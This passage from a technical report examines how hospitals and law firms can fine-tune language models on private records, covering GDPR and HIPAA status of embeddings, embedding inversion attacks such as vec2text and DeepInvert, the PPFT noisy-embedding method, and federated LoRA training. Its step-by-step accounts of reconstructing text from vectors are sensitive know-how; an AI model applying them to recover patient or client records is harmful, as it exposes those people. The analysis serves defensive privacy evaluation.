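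The European Commission went further in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data (Millendorf, *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position the member states agreed in October 2026 instead keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. An earlier draft said that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The text must still be negotiated with the European Parliament, so the current GDPR and the Court's ruling apply for now.

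A law firm's duty of confidentiality covers information about a client's affairs as well as names, so the firm has a further test to meet. The commentary to Rule 1.6 lets lawyers discuss a hypothetical case if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation. The masked memo about the listeria recall fails that test, and the rewritten memo also fails if Brightwater's lawyers might see it.

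### Embeddings, updates and weights

HIPAA does not mention embeddings, model updates or weights, so how it applies to them is debatable. Safe Harbor is a poor fit because nobody can read a vector and confirm that it contains no name. A vector computed from one patient's note may also count as a unique code, and the hospital may not derive such codes from information about the patient. Expert determination works better, provided the expert estimates how much text a recipient could recover. The hospital can avoid much of the difficulty by de-identifying the notes before computing anything, since a vector cannot contain more information about the patient than the text it came from.

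Under the GDPR, a hospital that sends a provider vectors instead of text may not be able to rely on *EDPS v SRB*, where Deloitte had only coded comments and lacked the key. If the original note contains a name and the provider can reconstruct the note from its vector, the provider gets the name without a key. The same reasoning applies to model updates, which are riskier when they come from few records or when the recipient sees each hospital's contribution separately. For the hospital itself, vectors and updates remain personal data as long as it can link them to its patients.

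The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed model weights separately in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of queries revealing it, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Storing numbers instead of text does not by itself make a model anonymous. Authorities decide case by case, looking at how the developer prepared the data, whether training used methods such as DP, and how the model held up against current attacks.

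By that standard, the Yale models that reproduced confirmed patient names would be hard to defend as anonymous. A model trained on de-identified notes would be easier to defend, but identifiers the software missed and distinctive patients like Maria Keller could weaken the claim. The easiest to defend would be a model trained on synthetic notes from a DP generator, provided that a small ε covers all of each patient's notes and no extraction attempt succeeds in testing. With LoRA, the hospital would have to show that the adapter file is anonymous.

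## Sending embeddings instead of text

A hospital can also leave its notes unchanged and send the provider only their embeddings, the vectors that represent each text. The provider's model works from these vectors, so no readable note leaves the hospital. How well this protects the notes depends on how much of the text the provider can reconstruct from the vectors.

### Learned prefixes and embedding prefixes

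The vectors the hospital sends form an embedding prefix, which software computes separately for each text. A learned prefix is the same for every input and stores what the model has learned from a whole collection of texts. Whoever trains it can normally read those texts.

Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu (2022) gave an early legal example of a learned prefix in *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation*. They trained the prefix to help the small model RoBERTa fill in missing words in legal text, mostly questions from public forums, then used it as the starting point for sorting questions by area of law. The method changed only about 0.1% of the model's parameters. With 32 labelled questions from Reddit, the classifier's F1 was 0.42, compared with 0.26 for a prefix that started from random values and 0.45 for full fine-tuning. With 256 questions, all three scored between 0.71 and 0.73, so training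 the prefix beforehand helped mainly when labelled examples were scarce.

The study aimed to save computation and labelled data, not to protect privacy. A law firm that asked a provider to train such a prefix on its memos would still have to hand them over. Only an embedding prefix could keep the text from the provider.

### How embedding inversion works

An embedding model turns a text into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning right angles. People can't read such a vector as text, so many institutions have treated it as safe to store or send.

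Embedding inversion reconstructs the text from the vector. The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It works as follows:

1. The attacker runs millions of public texts through the same embedding model. At 2023 prices, this cost about $35 for five million short documents.
2. The attacker trains a language model to guess a text from its vector.
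3. For a stolen vector, the attacker makes a guess, embeds it and compares the result with the stolen vector.
4. A second trained model, the corrector, uses the difference between the two vectors to write a better guess. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, keeping several candidates in each round.

The attacker needs to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights. On 32-token passages from Wikipedia, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% of the guesses were exact, and keeping several candidates raised this to 92.0%.

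Morris and colleagues also attacked clinical notes into which earlier researchers had inserted invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only those that contained a name. The attack recovered 89% of full names and reproduced 26% of the shortened notes exactly. It did best on general medical words such as "transferred" and worst on specific terms such as "hypoxic".

Longer texts are harder to recover. Against OpenAI's embedding model of the time, the attack reproduced 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts that averaged 81 tokens, though it still found most of the words in the longer texts (F1 of 0.84). A single vector for a whole discharge note of 1,500 tokens would probably not allow a word-for-word reconstruction. But search systems usually cut documents into short passages and store a vector for each, which makes inversion easier.

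*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Langerak, and co-authors, 2025) reproduced the main results and confirmed that the attack is sensitive to text length. The attack could even recover some passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. Rounding the numbers in each vector to 8 bits made recovery harder while preserving search quality.

Current commercial models are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text against newer models from OpenAI and Mistral and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Training took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. Ignoring capitalization, the attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reproduced 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones. The health texts were requests to a chatbot, many with stock openings such as "What are the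 symptoms of", so the rate does not carry over to clinical notes. A stronger attack could also recover more, since Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate.

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them. ALGEN uses a few leaked vectors to translate the victim's embeddings into those of the attacker's model, and Zero2Text needs no leaked examples or training. Every reconstruction attack in the paper's comparison needs either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. A hospital could therefore get some protection by keeping its embedding model secret, but this is difficult when the provider has to train its own model to process the vectors.

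### Adding noise to the vectors

One defence is to add random noise to each vector before sending it. Morris and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate. Search quality fell by about 2%, while the overlap between the reconstructed and original texts fell to 13% of its value without noise. However, the attacker in that test had not prepared for noise.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, tested an attacker who had. They point out that the ordinary attack suffers from noise twice if the attacker can only query the noisy version of the embedding model, because both the stolen vector and the vector of each guess are noisy. The corrector then chases random differences. Their attack first passes both vectors through a network that removes noise, even though the attacker never sees a clean vector to learn from. If the noise has a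 known standard deviation σ, the attacker can estimate the error of a denoiser h from the noisy vector y alone:

estimated error = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² × (sensitivity of h(y) to changes in y) − dσ²

Here d is the number of coordinates. The first term keeps the output close to the received vector. The second penalises a denoiser that follows every small change in y, because such a denoiser would mostly be copying the noise.

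On medical examination questions, this attack reached a ROUGE-L of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for vec2text trained on noisy vectors and 0.88 for vec2text with no noise. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and 1 is a perfect match. The noise in this test was mild. For one of the two embedding models, the noisy vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the originals. The result shows that light noise is a poor defence, but not what happens with much stronger noise.

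Language models that generate answers usually need one vector per token rather than one for the whole text, which gives an attacker more information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs produce different internal vectors in a language model, and they provide an algorithm that recovers the exact input. The hospital therefore cannot rely on the model's processing to make the text unrecoverable, and any protection has to come from what the hospital does to the vectors before sending them.

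*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) attacks nine defences that alter token vectors or the tokens themselves. The attacker simulates the defence on other text to get training examples whose original text is known. It also trains on the victim's altered vectors, whose text it doesn't know, by hiding parts of them and requiring consistent guesses. A provider would have plenty of these vectors. The table shows the results for medical examination questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

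| Defence | How it works | Answer quality | Tokens recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DPNR, ε = 15 | Rescales each coordinate, then adds noise | 0.73 | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| Santext, ε = 3 | Replaces words at random with similar ones | 0.54 | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| ObfusLM, ε = 1 | Shuffles the vocabulary secretly and mixes similar tokens | 0.47 | 80.4% | 76.9% |
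| DP-Forward, ε = 15 | Limits the overall size of the vectors, then adds noise | 0.02 | 8.4% | 15.1% |

*Answer quality (overlap with the reference answer) and token recovery, as measured by Huang and colleagues.*

The only defence that stopped the attack also made the answers useless. These recovery rates somewhat favour the attacker, who had trained on the same vectors that were under attack. In a separate test of ObfusLM on film reviews, recovery fell from 73.5% to 54.5% when the attacker had trained only on other vectors from the same source. Privacy and quality also conflicted less on simple tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, where some methods did reasonably well on both.

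*OSNIP* (2026) proposes another way to disguise embeddings on the client's machine, by moving them in directions that should barely affect the model's answers, and reports that this adds negligible computation. The method is designed for using a model rather than tuning one, and it was not among the nine that Huang and colleagues attacked.

### PPFT from the note to the answer

PPFT (privacy-preserving fine-tuning) uses embedding prefixes for both training and everyday use. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, which they presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. A request goes through five steps:

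1. **Encoding.** A small model, ModernBERT-large, runs on the hospital's own machine and produces one vector of 1,024 numbers for each token. Each vector also reflects the words around the token. An ordinary processor is enough to run it.
2. **Pooling.** The software averages every k consecutive vectors into one.
3. **Noise.** It adds a random vector to each average and rescales the result to length 1.
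4. **Projection.** The hospital sends these vectors to the provider, where a trained layer converts them to the width that the large model expects.
5. **Answering.** The large model reads the converted vectors as if they were the start of its input and writes the answer.

With k = 4, pooling turns a 200-token request into 200 / 4 = 50 vectors. The hospital sends 50 × 1,024 = 51,200 numbers instead of the 204,800 it would send without pooling. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the projection layer converts the 50 vectors to 4,096 numbers each. The model then processes 50 positions instead of 200, which reduces the provider's computation somewhat.

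Pooling hides detail because many groups of vectors have the same average. If the tokens "Maria", "Keller", "," and "47" form one group, the provider receives one vector for all four. But few combinations of four tokens make sense in a medical record, and the neighbouring vectors contain information about the same words, so a trained attacker can still narrow down the possibilities.

The noise comes from the Laplace mechanism in its version for vectors. The probability of drawing a noise vector n is proportional to

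exp(−ε × ‖n‖)

where ‖n‖ is its length. The software picks a random direction and then draws the length from a gamma distribution with a mean of d/ε, where d is the number of coordinates. A smaller ε gives longer noise vectors. Yoon and colleagues set ε to 75 in their main tests.

A general language model cannot interpret these vectors without training. The first stage uses only general data, such as public sets of instructions and questions, and adds no noise. It trains the encoder, the projection layer and a LoRA adapter on the large model together, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the embedding prefix in place of the request.

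The second stage adapts the model to medicine and law. The encoder stays frozen, and the client sends noisy vectors with the correct answers. The provider adjusts the projection layer and the LoRA matrices, so the model learns both the subject and how to handle the noise. The client never sends the text of its requests, and the provider can keep its model's weights private.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

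Yoon and colleagues tested PPFT on two sets of diagnosis questions, Pri-DDX and Pri-NLICE, and one set of legal questions, Pri-SLJA. All are multiple-choice and consist of synthetic cases about fictional people. They compared it with three other ways of protecting a request:

- **Word replacement** swaps each word at random for another with a similar meaning, under metric DP.
- **Paraphrasing** has a small language model rewrite the request with an instruction to hide personal information.
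- **PrivacyRestore** removes the sensitive phrases, such as symptoms, and sends the remaining text with one noisy vector that represents what it removed. The provider's model uses this vector to make up for the missing phrases.

| Method | Average | Pri-DDX (diagnosis) | Pri-NLICE (diagnosis) | Pri-SLJA (legal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPFT without noise | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.947 |
| PPFT | 0.731 | 0.592 | 0.698 | 0.905 |
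| PrivacyRestore | 0.634 | 0.578 | 0.542 | 0.783 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.376 | 0.465 | 0.289 | 0.373 |
| PPFT without domain adaptation | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.314 | 0.404 |
| Word replacement | 0.275 | 0.231 | 0.348 | 0.246 |

*Share of correct answers with the 8-billion-parameter model, k = 4 (Yoon and colleagues).*

Training on the noisy vectors roughly doubles the average score, from 0.355 to 0.731. With noise, PPFT keeps 95.6% of its noise-free score on the legal questions but only 64% on Pri-DDX, where the share of wrong diagnoses rises from 7% to 41%. A diagnosis may depend on one or two symptoms, which the noise can easily obscure. A hospital would not accept that error rate for diagnostic advice, although it might for a rough sorting task.

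The table doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the plain text of the same questions. Even the version without noise uses pooled embeddings, so the total loss in performance from using PPFT instead of ordinary fine-tuning is unknown. With a 1-billion-parameter model, PPFT averaged 0.570 with noise and 0.757 without it, and PrivacyRestore did better than PPFT on Pri-DDX.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because Yoon and colleagues give every method a nominal privacy budget of 150 but apply it to different things. The budget covers the whole request for word replacement, the one vector that represents everything removed for PrivacyRestore, and each vector separately for PPFT. A request of 106 tokens, the length they use in their Pri-DDX calculation, produces 27 vectors. Changing one word can alter all of them because the encoder takes context into account, so the total could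 reach 27 × 150 = 4,050. PPFT therefore adds less noise than it would need to keep the whole request within a budget of 150. PrivacyRestore has a different weakness, since it sends much of the request as readable text.

On general questions, the noise lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.609 to 0.528 for common sense and from 0.893 to 0.709 for reading comprehension. Training material for the first stage also came from both datasets, so these scores don't measure how well the model handles unfamiliar tasks.

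### What attackers recovered from PPFT

In the main attack, Yoon and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, to reconstruct requests from noise-free pooled vectors, then tested it on the noisy vectors for Pri-DDX. At ε = 75, ROUGE-L stayed below 0.25. The attacker recovered 0.7% of ages, 1.2% of the items in patients' histories and 10.0% of current symptoms. It got the patient's sex right 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. The same attack on PrivacyRestore recovered about a third of the symptoms and history items.

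A provider could do better than this, since it knows exactly how PPFT adds noise. When the attacker trained on noisy vectors, ROUGE-L rose to 0.44. A matching attack on PrivacyRestore reached up to 0.72. Larger groups of tokens gave more protection but made the answers worse:

| Tokens per vector (k) | Vectors for 200 tokens | Correct answers, legal questions | ROUGE-L, legal questions | ROUGE-L, Pri-DDX, attacker trained on noise |
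|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 90.5% | 0.405 | 0.440 |
| 8 | 25 | 83.6% | 0.355 | 0.338 |
| 16 | 13 | 76.3% | 0.324 | 0.180 |

*Accuracy and reconstruction at ε = 75 for different pooling sizes (Yoon and colleagues).*

Yoon and colleagues argue that much of this overlap is template wording. Every request in Pri-DDX follows the same pattern: a patient of a certain age and sex "has a history of" some conditions and "presents the symptoms of" others, followed by a question about the likely diagnosis. An attacker who has learned the pattern gets a fair score even with every medical detail wrong. The legal requests share a long standard instruction, which raises the attacker's scores in the same way.

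The published examples only partly support this argument. In one, the attacker trained on noise described a 46-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis as a 6-year-old woman. But its output contained two of the four items in his history and three of his seven symptoms. These may have been lucky guesses, because conditions such as diabetes and obesity are common in the data.

Another example, harder to dismiss, comes from an attacker model that had already been through PPFT's first stage of training and could therefore interpret the encoder's vectors, as the provider's own model can. Its overall ROUGE-L was 0.39. From the vectors for a 57-year-old man with involuntary eye movements and muscle spasms in the neck, it recovered his age, sex and neck spasms, and described the eye movements as "eye jumping". A few examples can't show how often this happens, and the recall figures for age, symptoms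 and history come from the weaker main attack. A hospital considering PPFT would need the same figures for the stronger attackers.

Some attacks failed. In one, the attacker searched for a text whose embedding matched the noisy vectors, without special training. ROUGE-L stayed below 0.06 when the attacker averaged all the vectors of a request into one, and it also stayed low when the attacker compared them group by group.

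Yoon and colleagues leave out other plausible attacks. They report no attacker that combines the better starting model with training on noisy vectors, and none of their attackers used the methods of *DeepInvert* or *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. Those methods learn from vectors whose text the attacker doesn't know, and the provider would collect thousands of such vectors in normal operation.

PPFT also cannot hide everything from the provider, because the vectors have to contain enough information for the provider's model to answer. If that model picks the right diagnosis 59% of the time, the provider can learn the diagnosis just as often, even if it never reconstructs a sentence.

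### What the guarantee means at ε = 75

PPFT's formal guarantee is metric DP, with distance measured between vectors. This follows from the noise formula. For two possible vectors u and u′, the log ratio of the probabilities of a noisy result y is ε × (‖y − u′‖ − ‖y − u‖), which is at most ε × ‖u − u′‖ by the triangle inequality.

If both vectors have length 1, they are at most 2 apart, so the worst-case log-loss, meaning the largest possible log of that ratio, is 2 × 75 = 150 for each vector. One result could therefore be e^150 times as likely under one text as under another, a number with 66 digits. For a request of 50 vectors, the bound is 7,500. Earlier, a log-loss of 8 was enough to allow an almost perfect membership attack, so the formal bound guarantees almost no privacy. Evidence for PPFT's privacy has to come from the attacks that researchers have tried.

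Yoon and colleagues reply that ε values are not comparable between forms of DP with different distance measures, and that in a space with many dimensions, a small ε produces so much noise that nothing useful remains. Both points are correct, but neither makes the guarantee adequate. The figure of 150 already takes the distance into account, so it can be compared with the log-loss in ordinary DP. The second point explains why the method needs a large ε, but it doesn't show that a large ε is safe.

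A worst-case bound can still be much too pessimistic, so it helps to look at the noise itself. Its typical length is the width of the vector divided by ε:

1,024 / 75 ≈ 13.7

If the original vector has length 1, the noise is almost 14 times as long, which helps explain why attackers struggle to reconstruct whole sentences. But the noise is spread over 1,024 directions, so its typical size along any one direction is only 13.7 / √1,024 ≈ 0.43, less than half the length of the original vector.

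This matters when an attacker already has two candidate texts and wants to know which one the hospital sent. The attacker can encode both and compare the hospital's vector with them along the direction in which they differ. If the candidates' vectors are at right angles, they are 1.41 apart, and the attacker will pick the right text about 95% of the time from a single noisy vector. With several vectors, the attacker will almost never be wrong. Candidates whose vectors lie closer together are harder to tell apart, but a request provides many vectors. The published tests measure reconstruction, so they don't cover this kind of attack. An opponent in a lawsuit who has obtained the vectors could use it to confirm that a law firm asked about a particular document.

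All these figures assume that each vector has length 1 before the software adds noise. That assumption appears in the privacy calculation in an appendix, but the method as described rescales vectors to length 1 only after adding the noise. If the encoder's vectors had a length of 20, for example, the noise would be shorter than the vectors and the worst-case log-loss would be 2 × 20 × 75 = 3,000 per vector. If their length had no limit, there would be no overall bound on the loss.

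Huang and colleagues found this problem in TextObfuscator, another of the nine defences they attacked. TextObfuscator adds noise without first limiting the size of the vectors, so it has no formal DP guarantee. Their attack recovered more than 90% of tokens at TextObfuscator's standard setting. Anyone who adopts PPFT should rescale the vectors both before and after adding noise, then repeat the accuracy tests, since rescaling may change the results.

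Sending the same text more than once also weakens the protection. If the software draws fresh noise each time, the provider can average the copies, and averaging four copies halves the noise. A chat that resends the whole conversation with every new question would create this problem. The hospital can avoid the problem by storing the noisy vectors for each passage and reusing them.

### What the provider still receives

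PPFT protects the request but not the correct answer, which the provider receives as plain text during the second stage of training. For multiple-choice questions, these answers are short, but they include diagnoses. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge notes would expose more, because the correct answer is the signed note itself, which summarises the chart extracts the hospital had disguised. Similarly, a law firm would hide its client's question but reveal its memo of advice.

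In the tests, Yoon and colleagues also left the answer options and the standard instruction unprotected for every method, so that all the models chose from the same list. A provider that sees five possible diagnoses already knows a good deal about the case. Once the model is in use, the provider also sees everything the model writes. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separate safeguards for outputs, such as filtering and masking.

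PPFT doesn't limit what the finished model remembers. The second stage is ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, and a model can memorize private details in them, as Furukawa and Oprea showed. The noise affects only the requests, so it doesn't prevent this. A provider could use DP-SGD in the second stage to protect the records from later users, but the hospital would have to trust the provider to do so, and the extra noise would probably reduce accuracy further.

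The evidence also comes from text that is much simpler than real records. The Pri requests are synthetic and follow fixed patterns, while discharge notes contain abbreviations, misspellings and events in no fixed order. Yoon and colleagues discarded examples in which the request and answer together exceeded 512 tokens, so a typical discharge note of 1,500 tokens would not fit. The provider also has to accept vectors as input and train its model to read them, which ordinary text services don't offer.

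The method suits tasks with short answers that reveal little, such as sending a referral letter to the right department. Diagnosis codes are a borderline case. The provider can learn very little about anyone from a common code with no name attached, but the code for acute intermittent porphyria, sent by a hospital in Maria Keller's town, could be enough to identify her.

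## Federated fine-tuning across hospitals or law firms

A hospital that treats one porphyria patient a year cannot teach a model much about the disease, but twenty hospitals together might. Federated fine-tuning lets them train one model jointly while each keeps its records on its own machines. They share only model updates, meaning the changes local training makes to the weights.

Every site needs its own copy of the base model, so federated fine-tuning normally uses open-weight models and doesn't involve a model provider. The outside parties are instead the partner institutions and whoever runs the server that combines the updates. That operator could be one of the hospitals, a university or a contractor.

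### One training round

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. With LoRA, a round has four steps:

1. The server sends every site the current joint LoRA matrices.
2. Each site trains them on its own records, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
3. Each site sends its changed matrices back.
4. The server averages them, weighting each site by its number of records, and starts the next round.

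Suppose three hospitals have 10,000, 5,000 and 5,000 notes, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If local training sets one number in the matrices to 0.4, 0.8 and 0 respectively, the joint value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.4. Training for longer between rounds reduces network traffic but lets the sites' models drift further apart.

Sites can also train prefixes together. Ye and colleagues did this and report results close to centralised training. They average the small networks that generate the prefixes because they see no theoretical justification for averaging the prefix vectors themselves.

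### Why averaging LoRA matrices goes wrong

LoRA adds the product BA to a layer's weights, but the server in step 4 averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately. Multiplying those two averages generally gives a different result from averaging the BA products.

Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one hospital has B = 2 and A = 0 while the other has B = 0 and A = 2. Both products are 0, so neither hospital has changed the layer. But when the server averages B and A separately, it gets B = 1 and A = 1, whose product is 1, so it introduces a change that neither hospital made. Averaging can also erase a change that both hospitals made. If one has B = A = 2 and the other has B = A = −2, both products are 4, but the averages are 0 and the change disappears.

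With more sites, separate averaging gives

(Σᵢ wᵢBᵢ)(Σⱼ wⱼAⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ BᵢAⱼ

where wᵢ is the weight of site i. The sum includes products of one site's B with another site's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these pairs "chimeric", because no site ever trained them to work together.

The error is smaller when every site starts the round from the same matrices. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, show that it then depends only on the changes made during the round, ΔBᵢ and ΔAᵢ. Their result is equivalent to

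error = −Σᵢ wᵢ (ΔBᵢ − average ΔB)(ΔAᵢ − average ΔA)

The error is zero if all sites make identical changes. It tends to grow when sites train longer between rounds or have very different records.

| Method | How it combines the sites' work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT | Averages A and B separately | Has the full error |
| FFA-LoRA | Freezes A at its random starting values and trains only B | Limits what the model can learn |
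| RoLoRA | Trains A in one round and B in the next | Only one matrix learns at a time |
| FLoRA | Stacks the sites' matrices side by side | Three sites at rank 16 produce an update of rank 48 |
| FlexLoRA | Averages the products and compresses the result to a low rank | Loses some detail and needs more computation |
| FedEx-LoRA | Averages separately, then adds the missing difference to the frozen weights | Changes the base model every round |
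| CFLoRA | Trains half of the numbers in each round, in matching pairs | Each round trains only half as much |

*Ways of combining LoRA matrices, as described by Ma and colleagues.*

At rank 16, CFLoRA treats BA as a sum of 16 parts, each a column of B multiplied by the matching row of A. In each round, the server randomly chooses for each part whether the sites can train the column or the row. Because a part's column and row never change in the same round, the error term vanishes. Ma and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on general language and commonsense benchmarks, but they did not test it on clinical or legal text.

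Compressing the update may lose little in practice. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) describes a medical image model trained with FlexLoRA. The compressed update kept an average of 94.6% of the original's strength, measured by its singular values. *FraQ* (2026) uses fewer computing resources for compression by never building the full-size matrix. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) proposes a nearly exact average that needs no more traffic than FedIT.

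### Sites whose records differ

A children's hospital and a heart clinic keep records that differ in content and style, as do a tax practice and a criminal defence firm. Local training therefore changes the model differently at each site, and averaging the resulting models may produce one that suits none of them. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) warns that such differences can make the joint model worse, and tests an extreme case in which the medical datasets are in different languages.

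Weighting each hospital's update by its number of records favours large hospitals. Even with twenty hospitals of equal size, if only one has porphyria patients, its update counts for 5% in each round, and the other nineteen updates dilute what its local model has learned about the disease.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, propose a way to adjust the weights. Their basic method, Fed-MedLoRA, averages A and B separately, as FedIT does. In Fed-MedLoRA+, the server first tests each site's update on a small set of labelled validation records. It then gives each site a weight proportional to

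number of records × exp(−validation loss)

If two hospitals have equally many notes and their updates have losses of 0.3 and 0.5, their weights are 55% and 45%, which is a mild adjustment. The validation set contained only five records, so a specialised hospital could lose influence simply because its patients are unlike the patients in those records. The published formulas also divide by the number of sites even though the weights already add up to 1, which would shrink both matrices in every round. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method should leave that division out.

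### Fed-MedLoRA on clinical notes

Li and colleagues used five collections of notes in which annotators had marked 42,198 entities and 41,570 relations:

| Collection | Source | Training documents | Test documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Intensive-care patients in Boston | 25 | 25 |
| MTSamples | Public website of sample medical transcripts | 96 | 50 |
| UTP | UT Physicians, Texas | 65 | 50 |
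| I2B2 | Partners Healthcare and Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | None | 50 |
| YNHH | Yale New Haven Health | None | 4 |

*The five collections in the Fed-MedLoRA study.*

The models had two tasks. In the entity task, they marked every medical problem, treatment, test and drug. In the relation task, they linked these to 16 kinds of detail, such as a drug's dosage or a symptom's severity. The strict F1 scores below count an entity as correct only if the model marks exactly the right words and gives the right type.

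The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 Instruct and a DeepSeek model built on Llama, over two rounds. They compared the federated versions with untuned models (including GPT-4o), models fine-tuned at a single site, and models trained on all the notes pooled. They also tested Bio_ClinicalBERT, a much smaller model pretrained on clinical notes.

| Training method | Entities, MIMIC-III | Entities, MTSamples | Relations, MIMIC-III | Relations, MTSamples |
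|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 0.345 | 0.437 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| Llama, single site | 0.803 | 0.843 | 0.648 | 0.721 |
| Llama, Fed-MedLoRA | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.817 |
| Llama, Fed-MedLoRA+ | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.826 |
| Llama, pooled notes | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.831 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT, pooled notes | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.590 | 0.584 |

*Strict F1 with two sites, MIMIC-III and MTSamples (Li and colleagues).*

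Federated training scored within a point of pooled training on every test. Even the basic version did well, so averaging A and B separately cannot have caused much error with two sites and two rounds.

The gain over single-site training is harder to interpret. On relations in MIMIC-III, Fed-MedLoRA+ scored 0.860 and single-site training scored 0.648. But the single-site score is an average over models trained at different sites, including one trained only on MTSamples, all tested on the same notes. A hospital deciding whether to join can't tell from this average how the joint model compares with one trained on its own notes.

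The comparison is fairer on notes from sites where neither model had trained. On UTP and I2B2, Fed-MedLoRA+ beat the single-site average by 3 to 6 points on entities and by 6 to 7 points on relations, which are smaller but still useful gains. I2B2 is not fully independent, though, because MIMIC-III also comes from Beth Israel Deaconess.

Adding UTP as a third training site did not improve results for every site. On MIMIC-III, federated training's entity score fell from 0.850 to 0.803 and its relation score from 0.860 to 0.771. Pooled training's scores fell less, from 0.856 to 0.840 for entities and from 0.867 to 0.851 for relations. The difference in notes therefore explains part of the decline, and it seems to have affected federated training more than pooled training.

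The study also tested FedSA-LoRA, a federated method in which sites share only A and keep B local. With three sites, it scored 0.298 for entities on UTP, barely above the untuned model's 0.256, while Fed-MedLoRA+ scored 0.898. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing only one matrix loses information. FedSA-LoRA is designed to give each site a personalised model, so a test of one joint model may also put it at a disadvantage.

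Sites do not all need the same labels. When MTSamples supplied only entity labels, relation scores fell by 3 to 6 points but stayed above the single-site average.

To simulate a hospital joining later, the researchers annotated 291 sentences from four de-identified Yale patient records, containing 488 entities. Without training on Yale notes, the three-site Fed-MedLoRA+ model scored 0.730, compared with 0.397 for the untuned model and 0.733 for pooled training. The test covers only entities, and four patients are too few to represent a health system. It also doesn't include a model fine-tuned at a single site, so it does not show whether a model from one other hospital would have worked as well for Yale.

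The researchers then split the MIMIC-III, MTSamples and UTP training data at random into as many as ten parts, treating each part as a site, and used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With ten sites, entity scores were 3.9 points lower than with pooled training and relation scores were 7.5 points lower, although the researchers put the difference at about 2% in the paper's discussion. Because random parts resemble one another far more than real hospitals do, these losses come from splitting the data into small pieces, and real differences between hospitals could add to them.

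Training the 8-billion-parameter model used at most 14 GB of GPU memory, which fits on a 16 GB consumer card. The two-site run took 6.9 hours of GPU time in total. The 1-billion-parameter model needed only 2.2 GB, but its scores were about 3 points lower for entities and up to 7 points lower for relations.

Li and colleagues give two figures for the saving in traffic, 98.5% and 99.48%. The parameter counts support the second:

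1 − 41,943,040 / 8,030,261,248 = 99.48%

At 32 bits per number, the LoRA matrices take up about 0.16 GB and the full model 29.9 GB. If two sites each send and receive the weights once per round, two rounds require eight transfers, which total 1.25 GB for the LoRA matrices and 239 GB for the full model.

Ye and colleagues argue that federated training of large models is unnecessary for simple classification, which smaller models handle well. The table partly supports this. Pooled Bio_ClinicalBERT was only 4 to 5 points behind pooled Llama on entities, but about 25 points behind on relations. A small model is a sensible first choice for hospitals that only want to sort referral letters.

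### What an update reveals

Even with a saving of 99.48%, the sites share an update of 160 MB, which is several hundred times larger than the text it was computed from. The MIMIC-III training notes contain 4,260 sentences, or about 0.4 MB assuming 100 characters per sentence, so the update is more than large enough to encode them.

Gradient inversion reconstructs training text from model updates. This works because a layer's gradient combines the vectors that passed through it, which come from the text. If a gradient was computed from a few sentences, most other sentences could not have produced it.

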